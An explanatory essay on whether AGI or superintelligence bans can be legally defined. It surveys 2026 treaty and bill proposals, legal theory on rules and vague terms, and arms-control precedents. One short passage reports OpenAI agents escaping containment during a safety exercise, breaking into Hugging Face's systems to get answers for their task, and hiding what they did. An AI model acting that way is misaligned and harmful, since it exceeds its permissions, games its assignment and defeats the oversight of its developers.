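# Banning artificial general intelligence and superintelligence by treaty: can the ban be defined?

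## Proposals to ban superintelligence and what they leave to be defined

A superintelligence ban is a proposed law or treaty that would forbid building artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people. Some versions would also restrict the work that leads up to it. According to Wikipedia's *Superintelligence ban*, the idea grew out of warnings about self-improving machines by writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky in the early twenty-first century. By the autumn of 2026, the proposals included a draft treaty and bills in London and Washington. Supporters fear that people would lose control of such a system, which could lead to human extinction. One of the critics' objections is that nobody can say precisely what the ban would cover.

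### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does roughly the full range of human mental work about as well as people do. A satnav falls well short because it can only plan routes, though it does so faster than any driver. An AI that a small firm could use as it would an office worker, to do the accounts one week and learn new booking software the next, would come close.

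Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all mental work. In chess, a free phone program beats the world champion, and no amount of practice will close the gap. Superintelligence would have a similar lead in science, business, persuasion and military planning. Definitions of AGI and ASI differ on how wide the range of work must be and on whom the AI must match or beat.

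People also disagree about how far off AGI and superintelligence are. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described both as theoretical. But OpenAI had released a model named Astra earlier that month, September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

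Astra was then a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Like a flagship phone, a frontier model loses the label when newer ones replace it, even though it has not changed. A rule about frontier models therefore applies to a different set of models each year.

A model contains billions of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets or changes them. When someone asks a chatbot for a recipe, the model uses the parameters fixed by earlier training and does not change them.

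Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying 3.7 by 2.1. Large training runs take more than 10^25 of them, a one followed by 25 zeros. By 2025, about 30 models had passed that mark, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4, according to an estimate in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) *Summary* of a draft treaty. MIRI is a Californian nonprofit.

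An inspector with access to the machines could count or at least estimate FLOP. But deciding whether a model is AGI takes judgement, and the company that made it may disagree with a rival or a court.

### Who has proposed a ban, and who opposes it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, published a short statement in October 2025. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, lasting until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and the public strongly supports it.

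A month later, MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted a full agreement of fifteen articles, framed as a bargain between the United States and China that other states would join later. Article I, modeled on the first article of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, forbids the parties to develop or deploy superintelligence. Later articles limit large training runs, gather AI chips into monitored sites and restrict some kinds of research. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt this text immediately. It outlines a sequence that begins with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, followed by secure channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs, and then binding limits.

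ControlAI, a nonprofit campaign group, works through legislators to win bans on superintelligence country by country, as a first step towards an international agreement. According to its *Superintelligent AI*, more than 125 lawmakers in the United Kingdom and more than 30 in Canada support the campaign. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the British text, which the group wrote with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg.

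The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced that bill on 8 September 2026. Besides creating new crimes, it would oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel had argued in PoliticsHome that a superintelligence would be a threat actor in its own right, as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else, rather than a weapon a country could wield. If that is correct, Britain gains something from a ban at home even when other countries go ahead. But a British ban does nothing about a system built abroad, which is the reason for seeking a treaty as well.

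Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. They asked him to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. It left open the possibility of narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November, but bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government support, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

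In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their own bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, covers both the American and British bills. The American bill is broader. According to Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and commit the United States to seeking international agreements. Individuals who violated the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

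An incident that July had added momentum to both bills. More than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped containment during a safety exercise. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI firm, to find answers for their assignment and tried to hide what they were doing, Axios reported.

Opponents have different objections. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in a statement (ITIF, 2026) that a ban would sacrifice medical and economic gains based on predictions about what AI might become, and would give China the lead. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' worry, praised them for raising it but declined to endorse the ban, asking for "a more measured approach".

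Castro disagrees with the sponsors partly about scope. He describes the bill as a ban on advances in AI as such, but Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and that medical breakthroughs could continue. Which description is more accurate depends on how much the bill's wording covers. A treaty would answer the separate point about China, provided that each side could tell what the other had promised to give up.

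### The diplomatic situation in late 2026

AI took up much of the opening week of the UN General Assembly, from 21 September. On Monday, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and a group of 22 states led by Finland and Norway issued a declaration supporting human control of AI. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a more responsible pace of development. On Wednesday, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. In *Statement*, FLI's president, Aguirre (2026), welcomed all this but pressed governments for stronger measures, including licensing and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI.

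The declaration of the 22 countries falls short of a superintelligence ban. "Human control" describes how people relate to a machine, whereas a superintelligence ban identifies the prohibited machines by their ability. A state could sign the declaration in good faith and keep building more capable systems, as long as it believed it could control them.

President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Roll Call reported that he also said he would now call AI "superintelligence", because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake". In the same remarks, he described a race in which whoever wins superintelligence wins.

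Later that week President Xi Jinping of China came to Washington for a three-day summit. Xi told Trump that the two largest AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). The summit brought no major breakthroughs, but both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next meeting due by November, and said in a fact sheet that the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's summary in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

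A channel between officials is close to an early step on MIRI's path, so supporters of a treaty have some reason to be encouraged. The terminology is less helpful to them, because the White House uses "superintelligence" so broadly that a treaty clause against developing it would also ban spam filters. The SI Dialogue could meet for years without discussing superintelligence in the campaigners' sense. Even the channel that the two governments agreed on is not fully defined, since Berkowitz noted that it was not clear what kind of incident would justify using it.

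In January 2026, Britain's House of Lords heard that both the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone can achieve it were matters of "ongoing debate", in an exchange on superintelligent AI reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers could not agree how far AI rules should go or which risks they should address.

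### Slogan, statute and treaty

How much this looseness matters depends on the kind of text the word appears in. ControlAI's website describes superintelligent AI as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". This works well as a slogan because readers grasp the scale of the worry, and people who would never agree on a test for "powerful" can sign the same letter. The wording doesn't have to be precise, because no one can be imprisoned for violating a slogan.

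A petition to the UK Parliament can be accepted without defining the superintelligence it seeks to ban. Officials rejected *Prevent the development of artificial general super intelligence*, which called for an international coalition to stop such research, because it was unclear what the petitioner wanted from the government or Parliament. They accepted *Seek a global ban on superintelligence*, in which Woolley asks the government to seek a global agreement. Neither petitioner defined superintelligence, but Woolley was clearer about who should do what.

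A criminal statute has to let people find out in advance whether what they are doing is a crime. When ControlAI drafted one, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, it replaced the slogan with a different test. In short, the test is whether a system could seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom by overcoming its government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. The text before Parliament may differ from this draft. Anyone who worked towards such a system, intentionally or recklessly, could face life imprisonment, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. With penalties this severe, engineers will want to know exactly what counts. Some vagueness is still tolerable because a state can reduce it later. The Home Secretary would fill in parts of the scheme by regulation, and judges would settle doubtful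 cases as they came up.

On 3 September, the American sponsors described what they meant to ban in three different ways. Sanders wrote on X of a mind smarter than any human. The press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described systems that surpass human intelligence, and the summary by Sanders and Casar described systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. The three descriptions are interchangeable in a campaign, but in a statute the word "match" would bring AGI under the ban. If Brockman was right about Astra, it might also have covered a product that OpenAI released the same day.

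A treaty needs even more precision, because there is no legislature above the parties to issue regulations and usually no court that both must obey. Each government interprets the text for itself, in its own language, and has an incentive to read its own duties narrowly and its rival's broadly. MIRI deals with this by stating the prohibition in general terms and basing most day-to-day duties on things an inspector can measure, such as the size of a training run and the number of chips at a site. A joint technical body would revise the figures as the technology changed, but either government could veto a revision.

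MIRI's Article XII would permit sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military strikes, given credible evidence that somebody is trying to develop superintelligence. Vague wording matters more there than in a petition, because it could decide whether a bombing raid was lawful.

Negotiators also cannot copy the wording of a national law. ControlAI's draft would oblige the British government to seek a worldwide prohibition of superintelligence, but it defines a superintelligent system by the damage it could do to the security of the United Kingdom. China has no reason to sign a treaty with that definition. Negotiators would have to rewrite it around the security of all the parties, and then decide whether it covers a system that could defeat the police of a small state but not the army of a large one.

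If the United States and China wanted a ban, their lawyers would need a text that an inspector in Shenzhen and a prosecutor in California would apply to the same machines. A company would also need to be able to check its plans against that text before starting a training run.

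## The argument that an undefinable thing cannot be banned

Critics of a ban doubt that anyone can write such a text. Their objection often comes as a single sentence, but it works as an argument in four steps:

1. A ban must say what it bans.
2. It must say so in terms that people can apply before the thing exists.
3. No definition of AGI or superintelligence does this.
4. So nobody can ban either of them.

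For most products, demanding a definition before the product exists would be too strict. Governments phased out leaded petrol after drivers had burned it for half a century, and although the delay did great harm, the ban still worked. Supporters of a superintelligence ban can't count on a late ban working, because they fear that nobody could withdraw the first such system. Their own fear therefore supports the demand for a definition in advance.

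Even if no definition written so far is workable, someone might still write one that is. To reach their conclusion, critics need to show that a workable definition is impossible, or at least that it won't arrive in time. Supporters could also leave superintelligence undefined and restrict something its builders would need, such as large numbers of AI chips. That only helps if supporters can define what they are restricting and nobody can build superintelligence without it.

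### Defining AGI by the harm it could do

Some campaigners define AGI as whatever AI could lead to human extinction. Katalina Hernández (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, argued that this fails as law because a rule that depends on the final outcome can't apply until the damage is done, and extinction would leave nobody to enforce it. Hernández wants a ban to succeed. She agrees with the critics that a ban must define its target in advance and that this definition doesn't, but she thinks a better one is possible. She would prohibit precursor capabilities, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without help, and define them as exactly as nuclear treaties define quantities of plutonium.

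"Could lead to" describes a danger, and the law often forbids dangers, so her argument goes too far if taken literally. Police can arrest a drunk driver who hasn't hit anyone. The real trouble is that there is little evidence for judging this danger. Researchers know how alcohol affects driving because they have studied many crashes, but they have no similar record for judging how likely a new model is to cause extinction. Two honest experts could examine the same model and give very different odds. ControlAI's draft British bill has a milder version of this problem, because a prosecutor would have to show that a system could overcome the country's defenses even if it had never tried.

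Hernández gives examples of laws that already apply before harm occurs. European regulators can fine a company for inadequate data security even if nobody has broken in. In the United States, supplying restricted software without a license is an offense whatever the supplier intended. Both examples support her point about timing, but the first fits poorly with her point about precision, because European regulators enforce the imprecise standard of "adequate" security before any breach.

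A reader of her post objected that most proposals they had heard of set limits on training compute or chips instead. Hernández conceded that her claim was probably too broad and said she had campaigning circles in mind. Her criticism applies little to the day-to-day duties in MIRI's draft treaty, which depend mostly on things an inspector can count.

### Banning the attempt

Another reply is to define the crime by what people are trying to do. The blogger TsviBT (2024), in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, asked whether the lack of a definition really rules out a ban. Courts decide whether a killing was murder by judging what the killer intended and believed, even though nobody can observe that directly. A government could similarly make it illegal to conspire to write an AGI, or to pay someone whose job description explicitly mentions making one. TsviBT compares this to a company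 founded to build a nuclear bomb. The police would presumably close it long before it smuggled any uranium, even if the staff protested that they were only doing theoretical math on a whiteboard.

This answers the premise about timing well, since a plan exists before the machine does, but it answers the premise about definitions less well. In a murder trial, the killer's intention may be unclear, but everyone agrees that the victim is dead. People who conspire to build a bomb are also planning to build a known object. But people accused of conspiring to build AGI could admit everything they planned and deny that it was AGI. TsviBT saw this difficulty and gave the example of a lab that says it is building a scientific tool that is good at thinking and bad at acting.

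Labs would also drop the term AGI from their job advertisements once the law took effect, but the law might still achieve something. TsviBT expects even an evadable ban to slow research, because researchers like to publish and to feel that society approves of their work. The claim that nobody can ban AGI is much easier to defend if "ban" means preventing the research rather than making it illegal. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What could a policy banning AGI look like* distinguished between making such research illegal in the United States and ensuring that nobody anywhere does it, including intelligence agencies. The commenter's example was the American export rules on strong encryption software, which made the exports unlawful without preventing them.

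Hernández paraphrased TsviBT's question as whether fuzzy definitions are a problem when the legal system uses them all the time. She answered that if a court confuses murder with manslaughter, the result is tragic but civilization survives. She also expects companies to do as much as any legal limit allows. Multinationals arrange their taxes to stay within the law while defeating much of its purpose, and she guesses that they get away with "maybe 80%". An AGI ban that companies could avoid to that extent would be useless.

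She assumed that a ban would resemble the European Union's AI Act, which relies mainly on fines and does not stop a company from building a prohibited system internally. The British and American bills of September 2026 carry prison sentences instead. That makes it harder for companies to treat penalties as a business expense, but their lawyers would still look for gaps.

A sharp line isn't clearly the better choice when errors could do great harm, however. Tax planners can stay just inside the law partly because they know where the limit is. A commenter named Harold, who works in Tokyo, told Hernández that Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps some lines ambiguous, publishing guidance but reserving the right to decide when a company has broken the spirit of the law. She replied that companies might move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules. The Japanese approach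 also needs a single authority to make the final decision, and treaties usually lack one.

One reader suggested allowing for error in another way, by starting with too broad a definition and narrowing it as knowledge improves. A second went further, proposing to treat every system as AGI unless it is "verifiably incapable", for example because its developers trained it only on protein structures. Someone objected that, by the same reasoning, a glass of tap water would count as a nuclear weapon. Another commenter replied that people can rule out many things with confidence. There were no nuclear weapons in 1925, so nothing built to a 1925 design is one. Under this proposal, negotiators would define what is clearly safe, which is easier than defining AGI because examples of safe systems already exist. The drawback is that harmless new systems would have to wait for permission.

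Other readers said a ban need not specify what it bans, at least while it is a campaign demand. One cited the American assault weapons ban. Its supporters used a short name, while the statute listed particular models and features, along with magazines that held more than ten rounds. Hernández did not object to the slogan, but she said campaigners need an answer when a lawmaker asks for specifics. Another reader thought the same law showed the danger of specifics, because many of the listed features were largely cosmetic and more powerful hunting rifles remained legal. The definition was exact but poorly connected to the drafters' aim of reducing gun deaths.

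### Rules, standards and the vehicle in the park

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. "Do not drive above 50 km/h" is a rule, and "do not drive dangerously" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard required afterwards. A driver can check the speedometer against the limit, but may have to guess what a judge will call dangerous.

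A standard alone is therefore risky, because the first judgment on a superintelligence might come too late. But a treaty can combine a standard with specific rules. One commenter imagined the leaders of the United States and China publishing a long list of forbidden activities and adding that any newly discovered route to superintelligence was also forbidden. Hernández doubted that this would work, because companies would tell their lawyers to find a way around whatever the governments signed. The general clause would still give the governments grounds to act against a method that nobody had thought to list, although they would have to agree that the clause applied.

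The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is debatable whether it covers roller skates or a toy automobile. Hart held that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. If he is right, the critics of a ban are asking for more precision than a law needs, and "superintelligence" could be a usable legal term without an exact boundary, just as "vehicle" is.

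The comparison is imperfect because every judge has seen a car, while people can only imagine something that is clearly a superintelligence. They can point to things that clearly aren't, such as a satnav. A word's meaning can also become unclear when something new appears, as often happens in AI. For example, "vehicle" may have seemed clear in a park's rules until delivery drones were invented. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945 for this possibility of future vagueness, and Hart later applied it to law.

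Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied to Hart that judges understand a rule by its purpose, even in easy cases. Suppose a rule bans vehicles from a park, and some patriots want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal there as a memorial. A dictionary definition of "vehicle" won't settle whether the rule forbids the memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, describes Fuller's position as the view that a rule's language can never determine a legal outcome by itself.

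Fuller's second example is closer to the problem of an AI that doesn't exist yet. A law imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police bring in a passenger who dozed off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. They also bring in a man who had settled down with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger slept, but a judge who considers the law's purpose might well fine the other man. In the same way, a judge could treat an unfinished attempt at superintelligence as a violation. Judging by purpose works less well under a treaty when the government interpreting it has an expensive project of its own to protect.

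Criminal law limits this flexibility. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Johnson v. United States* (2015), a man with earlier convictions had received a 15-year sentence under a law on violent felonies. The law covered any crime involving conduct that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary case of each crime, such as possessing a short-barreled shotgun, and decide how risky it was. The Court struck down the clause because it combined uncertainty about how to estimate the risk with uncertainty about how much risk was enough.

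A criminal ban on "AI that could cause extinction" would leave the same two questions open. An expert witness would have to imagine what the system might do, and nothing in the text would settle whether a one-in-a-thousand chance was enough. Prosecutors could reasonably reply that the Supreme Court said its decision did not put laws about "substantial risk" in doubt, because those laws generally concern what a person did on a particular occasion. They could argue that building a particular machine is also a real act. The Court added that even clear laws produce close cases. It was more troubled that lower courts disagreed about what they were supposed to assess. A definition of superintelligence could therefore be upheld despite disputes over borderline systems, but it would be vulnerable if one court measured test scores and another considered military danger.

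This constitutional rule applies to American law rather than to treaties themselves. But to imprison people for violating the treaty, the United States would need a criminal statute that satisfied the rule.

### How lawmakers have defined AI

Legislators have already had this trouble with the broader term "artificial intelligence". *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) draws six requirements for legal definitions from European and American law and from good drafting practice. A definition should not cover things that don't need regulating (over-inclusion) or miss things that do (under-inclusion). It should be precise and understandable. Officials should be able to apply it with little effort, using information they normally have. It should also be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

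Schuett judged existing definitions of AI over-inclusive, under-inclusive and vague, and found only their flexibility satisfactory. He acknowledges that these are his own judgments, but he gives reasons for each. For example, many definitions compare machines with human intelligence, which is itself a disputed idea. He answers the argument that courts cope with vague words by saying that vagueness is a matter of degree and "AI" is near the extreme. Leaving the word to the courts would only give judges the same problem of defining it.

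Schuett thinks lawmakers should define the sources of risk instead. The European Commission in effect did this in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. He calls the term AI in that proposal an "empty shell" and finds the substance in annexes that list techniques and high-risk uses. A superintelligence treaty could use its main term in the same way. Schuett also doubts that anyone can define the generality of AGI well enough for law, and suggests defining capabilities that could lead to AGI. Hernández arrived at much the same remedy.

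Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, published in the Wayne Law Review, is the largest survey here of the laws themselves. He collected one hundred texts from 62 countries and international bodies, including regulations, national strategies and international agreements. He found them through news reports, tracking services, law firm alerts and similar sources, and kept those that dealt specifically with AI and that governments or international bodies had enacted or adopted. He then coded the words of each definition by hand and grouped them into themes.

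| What the text contains | Number of texts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Autonomy or decision-making | 54 |
| A particular substrate, usually a machine | 48 |
| A "system" | 48 |
| Learning or adapting | 46 |
| Generating output | 42 |
| Mimicking human attributes | 36 |
| Objectives or goals | 33 |
| Inference or reasoning | 31 |
| No definition at all | 32 |
| Specific technical architectures | 17 |

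Weitzel speaks of one hundred definitions, but 32 of the texts contain none, so his other counts come from the remaining 68. Autonomy therefore appears in about four-fifths of the definitions. He also reports that a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions so broad that they would cover a sundial or a cheap calculator. The sample is not comprehensive, and "AI" is a much wider category than superintelligence, so the survey can't show that superintelligence is undefinable. But it gives little reason to expect governments to write a good definition without help.

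The texts with no definition include the Bletchley and Seoul declarations on AI. Governments can agree on a text without defining its subject, although this is easier when the text requires little of them. Weitzel found that some binding laws lack a definition too. So the premise that a ban must define what it bans is false as a description of how states behave, though defining it is still good advice for anyone who wants the ban to work.

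### Five tests of a workable definition

A treaty definition has to apply in advance, so that a company can check its plans and an inspector can stop a forbidden project before it succeeds. This test comes from the premise about timing, and it is the test on which definitions based on outcomes do worst.

A rival state also has to be able to check whether a system meets the treaty's definition. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recommends that each part of a legal definition correspond to something that people can observe or document. A domestic regulator can demand a company's emails and question its engineers, but a foreign inspector sees only what the treaty and the host government allow. A definition based on developers' intentions is therefore much harder to apply in a treaty than in domestic law.

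The definition should not be badly over-inclusive or under-inclusive. Likeness to humans is a poor guide, as Weitzel shows. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, persuaded many people that it was intelligent by following simple rules on a computer less powerful than the one in a modern sprinkler system, whereas a powerful machine may be good at things that people do badly. Over-inclusion and under-inclusion need not count equally. If Hernández is right about the consequences of error, it is better for the treaty to delay some harmless projects than to miss a dangerous one, but governments won't sign a treaty that forbids too much.

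A treaty's definition also has to keep working as technology changes. Schuett found that definitions based on particular techniques are precise, but he could not say whether they would last, since developers may switch to other techniques. Negotiators can use general terms that stay accurate for longer, or exact figures that someone is authorized to update.

Finally, the definition should be hard to game. Schuett's list omits this test, but Hernández's tax example shows why it should be added. A line that fits well when negotiators draw it may fit badly a year later because developers have rearranged their work to stay just below it. Doing well on all five tests at once is difficult. Replacing exact figures with general words usually makes a definition harder to game, but also harder to check and more open to disagreement.

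### Five hard cases

Easy examples won't reveal much about a definition, since almost any wording would exclude a satnav. The following cases are harder.

A current frontier agent can finish a programming job that would take a skilled person all day, then make a mistake in a simple task that a new office worker would get right. Whether it matches human performance depends on which tasks the examiner chooses and how much each one counts. A ban limited to superintelligence should probably not cover this agent, but a ban that includes AGI might, and the treaty text should make clear which result the parties want.

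A narrow scientific system can be far better than people at one thing, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. Casar said that medical breakthroughs could continue under the American bill, so a definition that forbids such a system is too broad. But the treaty can't exempt all narrow systems, because one that was superhuman only at designing better AI might be what the treaty is meant to stop.

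Developers can train a small model on a large one's outputs, a method called distillation. The small model can acquire much of the large model's ability with far less computation. One commenter on Hernández's post recalled that a related advance spread quickly. About four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, university researchers could add reasoning to an existing model for under $5,000. If a treaty restricts the large model, the small one shouldn't be exempt merely because its own training took little computation.

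A large team of AI agents may be able to do what no single agent can, just as a company can build an airliner that none of its employees could build alone. If ten thousand agents, each below the treaty's limit, together run a research laboratory, an inspector who tests them one at a time will find nothing forbidden. Treating the whole team as one "system" helps only if the treaty defines where a system ends. That is hard because, as Weitzel notes, software can span many programs with different owners.

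The last case is a training run that its developers haven't finished or tested. There is no final model to examine, and even the developers may not know what the model will be able to do. An inspector can look at the plans, the chips and perhaps a partly trained version. Like the man with the pillow in Fuller's railway station, the developers have prepared to do what the law forbids but haven't yet done it. If the treaty applies only to finished systems, the inspector has to let them continue.

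## How arms control treaties have defined what they ban

Arms control treaties oblige states to give up weapons, so they are a better test than the Bletchley and Seoul declarations of whether a ban must define what it bans. Some treaties leave the banned object undefined. Others define it by its purpose, list it, or set a numerical limit, and many treaties combine several of these methods.

### Leaving the banned object undefined

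In the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, states without nuclear weapons promise "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". The treaty does not define a nuclear weapon, but it does define a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That definition had to be exact because it determined which five countries could keep their nuclear weapons.

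"Manufacture" is harder to define, because a country can prepare most of what it needs before it has a weapon. William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, told senators in 1968 that making a component useful only in a bomb would count as manufacture, but enriching uranium for a peaceful program under inspection would not. This was one government's interpretation and not part of the treaty. When Iran later enriched uranium well beyond what ordinary power reactors need, the dispute was about its intentions and inspectors' access, not the definition of a nuclear weapon.

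One borderline case did arise. Scientists can fire lasers at a fuel pellet a few millimeters across and release a tiny burst of nuclear energy, so the apparatus might seem to be a "nuclear explosive device". At the NPT's 1975 review conference, the United States stated that it is not one, provided that a vessel contains the burst without damage. American officials still relied on that statement two decades later, in their commentary on *Article I* of the nuclear test ban. The five nuclear states have also agreed on shared terms in four languages in the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), but they did so outside the NPT and long after it took effect.

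The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. The omission caused an argument over hydronuclear experiments, in which scientists use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium or uranium, releasing a small amount of nuclear energy. Negotiators disagreed about whether the ban should cover these experiments, according to Goldblat (1997). According to a history by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, the Clinton administration for a time counted any nuclear yield up to the equivalent of 1.8 kg of explosive as "zero".

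President Clinton announced on 11 August 1995 that the United States would support a "zero yield" Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), according to his message in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Treaty Document 105-28* (1997). *The CTBT and Zero Yield* (Dorsey, 2010) points out that neither "zero" nor "yield" appears in the treaty's text. The zero-yield reading rests on the negotiating record, according to the Arms Control Association. American officials had decided at the start that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. Instead, they made clear which work they would continue, such as computer modeling, laser fusion and experiments with fissile material that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction.

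Thirty years later, governments still argue about compliance. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) described an American experiment that imitated a nuclear test in an underground cavity, which muffles the shock. The experiment was meant to improve detection of a kind of test that China is alleged to be conducting in secret. A more exact definition would do little to settle that allegation, because the difficulty is finding out what happened underground. The test ban is also a weaker precedent than the NPT because it has never entered into force. All 44 states listed in an annex to the treaty must ratify it first, and several have not.

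### Defining a weapon by its purpose

Many poisons have ordinary uses, so the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans them according to their intended purpose. It covers toxic chemicals and their precursors "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Chlorine is lawful at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in a barrel bomb. The rule also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

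The reference to quantities makes the rule easier to enforce, because inspectors can treat the amount of a chemical as evidence of its purpose. A laboratory can explain a few grams of nerve agent by showing that it tests gas masks, but it would struggle to explain a ton.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention takes the same approach. It prohibits holding germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The Soviet Union joined and then built an enormous secret weapons program, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The problem was the lack of inspectors rather than the definition, since no reading of it could have justified anthrax by the ton.

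Countries can still dispute which purposes a treaty allows. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows some use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anesthetic gas into a Moscow theater to end a hostage siege, and more than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. The treaty's members argued for years about whether the law enforcement exception covered such drugs. In 2021 a majority decided that it does not cover spraying them as an aerosol, and Russia voted against the decision.

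Defining the ban by a system's purpose would work badly for superintelligence, because supporters of a ban fear a system built to cure diseases as much as one built for war. Negotiators of the nuclear test ban faced a similar problem. China wanted to keep the option of nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as large-scale digging. Other governments replied that any nuclear explosion could teach its makers something of military value, and China eventually gave way. The treaty therefore covers "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapon tests.

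The idea of inferring purpose from quantity is more useful. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is another version of MIRI's proposal. It defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector could not measure that, so the parties would presume that anyone who develops AI without authorization and beyond the treaty's limits is aiming for superintelligence. They would treat a huge training run as evidence of purpose, like a ton of nerve agent. But companies have many ordinary commercial reasons for a huge training run, whereas a ton of nerve agent has no innocent use. The presumption would often be false, and in practice the parties would be banning large training runs whatever their purpose.

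### Lists and numbers

A ban leaves the least room for interpretation when the treaty lists each item it covers. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the great naval powers listed by name the warships they would scrap. This method works for objects that already exist, but negotiators cannot name AI systems that have not been built yet.

The chemical convention also has lists, called schedules, but they mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors visit, and they do not limit the ban. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the agent was not on any schedule, but it was still a chemical weapon under the general definition. The parties added Novichok agents to the schedules the following year. The convention has combined lists with a general definition since it took effect in 1997. Hernández doubted that a similar combination,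 a list of forbidden activities backed by a general clause, would work for AI.

Numerical limits in treaties are less exact than they look. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with yields above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. In 1976 each side declared that it would respect the limit if the other did, but the treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments agreed on new verification protocols. In between, American officials said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. They estimated yields from distant seismic readings, which depend on the rock around the explosion. The two governments had expected some error and had an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

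Limits on numbers also require counting rules. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty limited each side to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads. But it counted some bombers as carrying one warhead each, although they could carry many more, so a side's official total could be lower than the number of warheads it could deploy.

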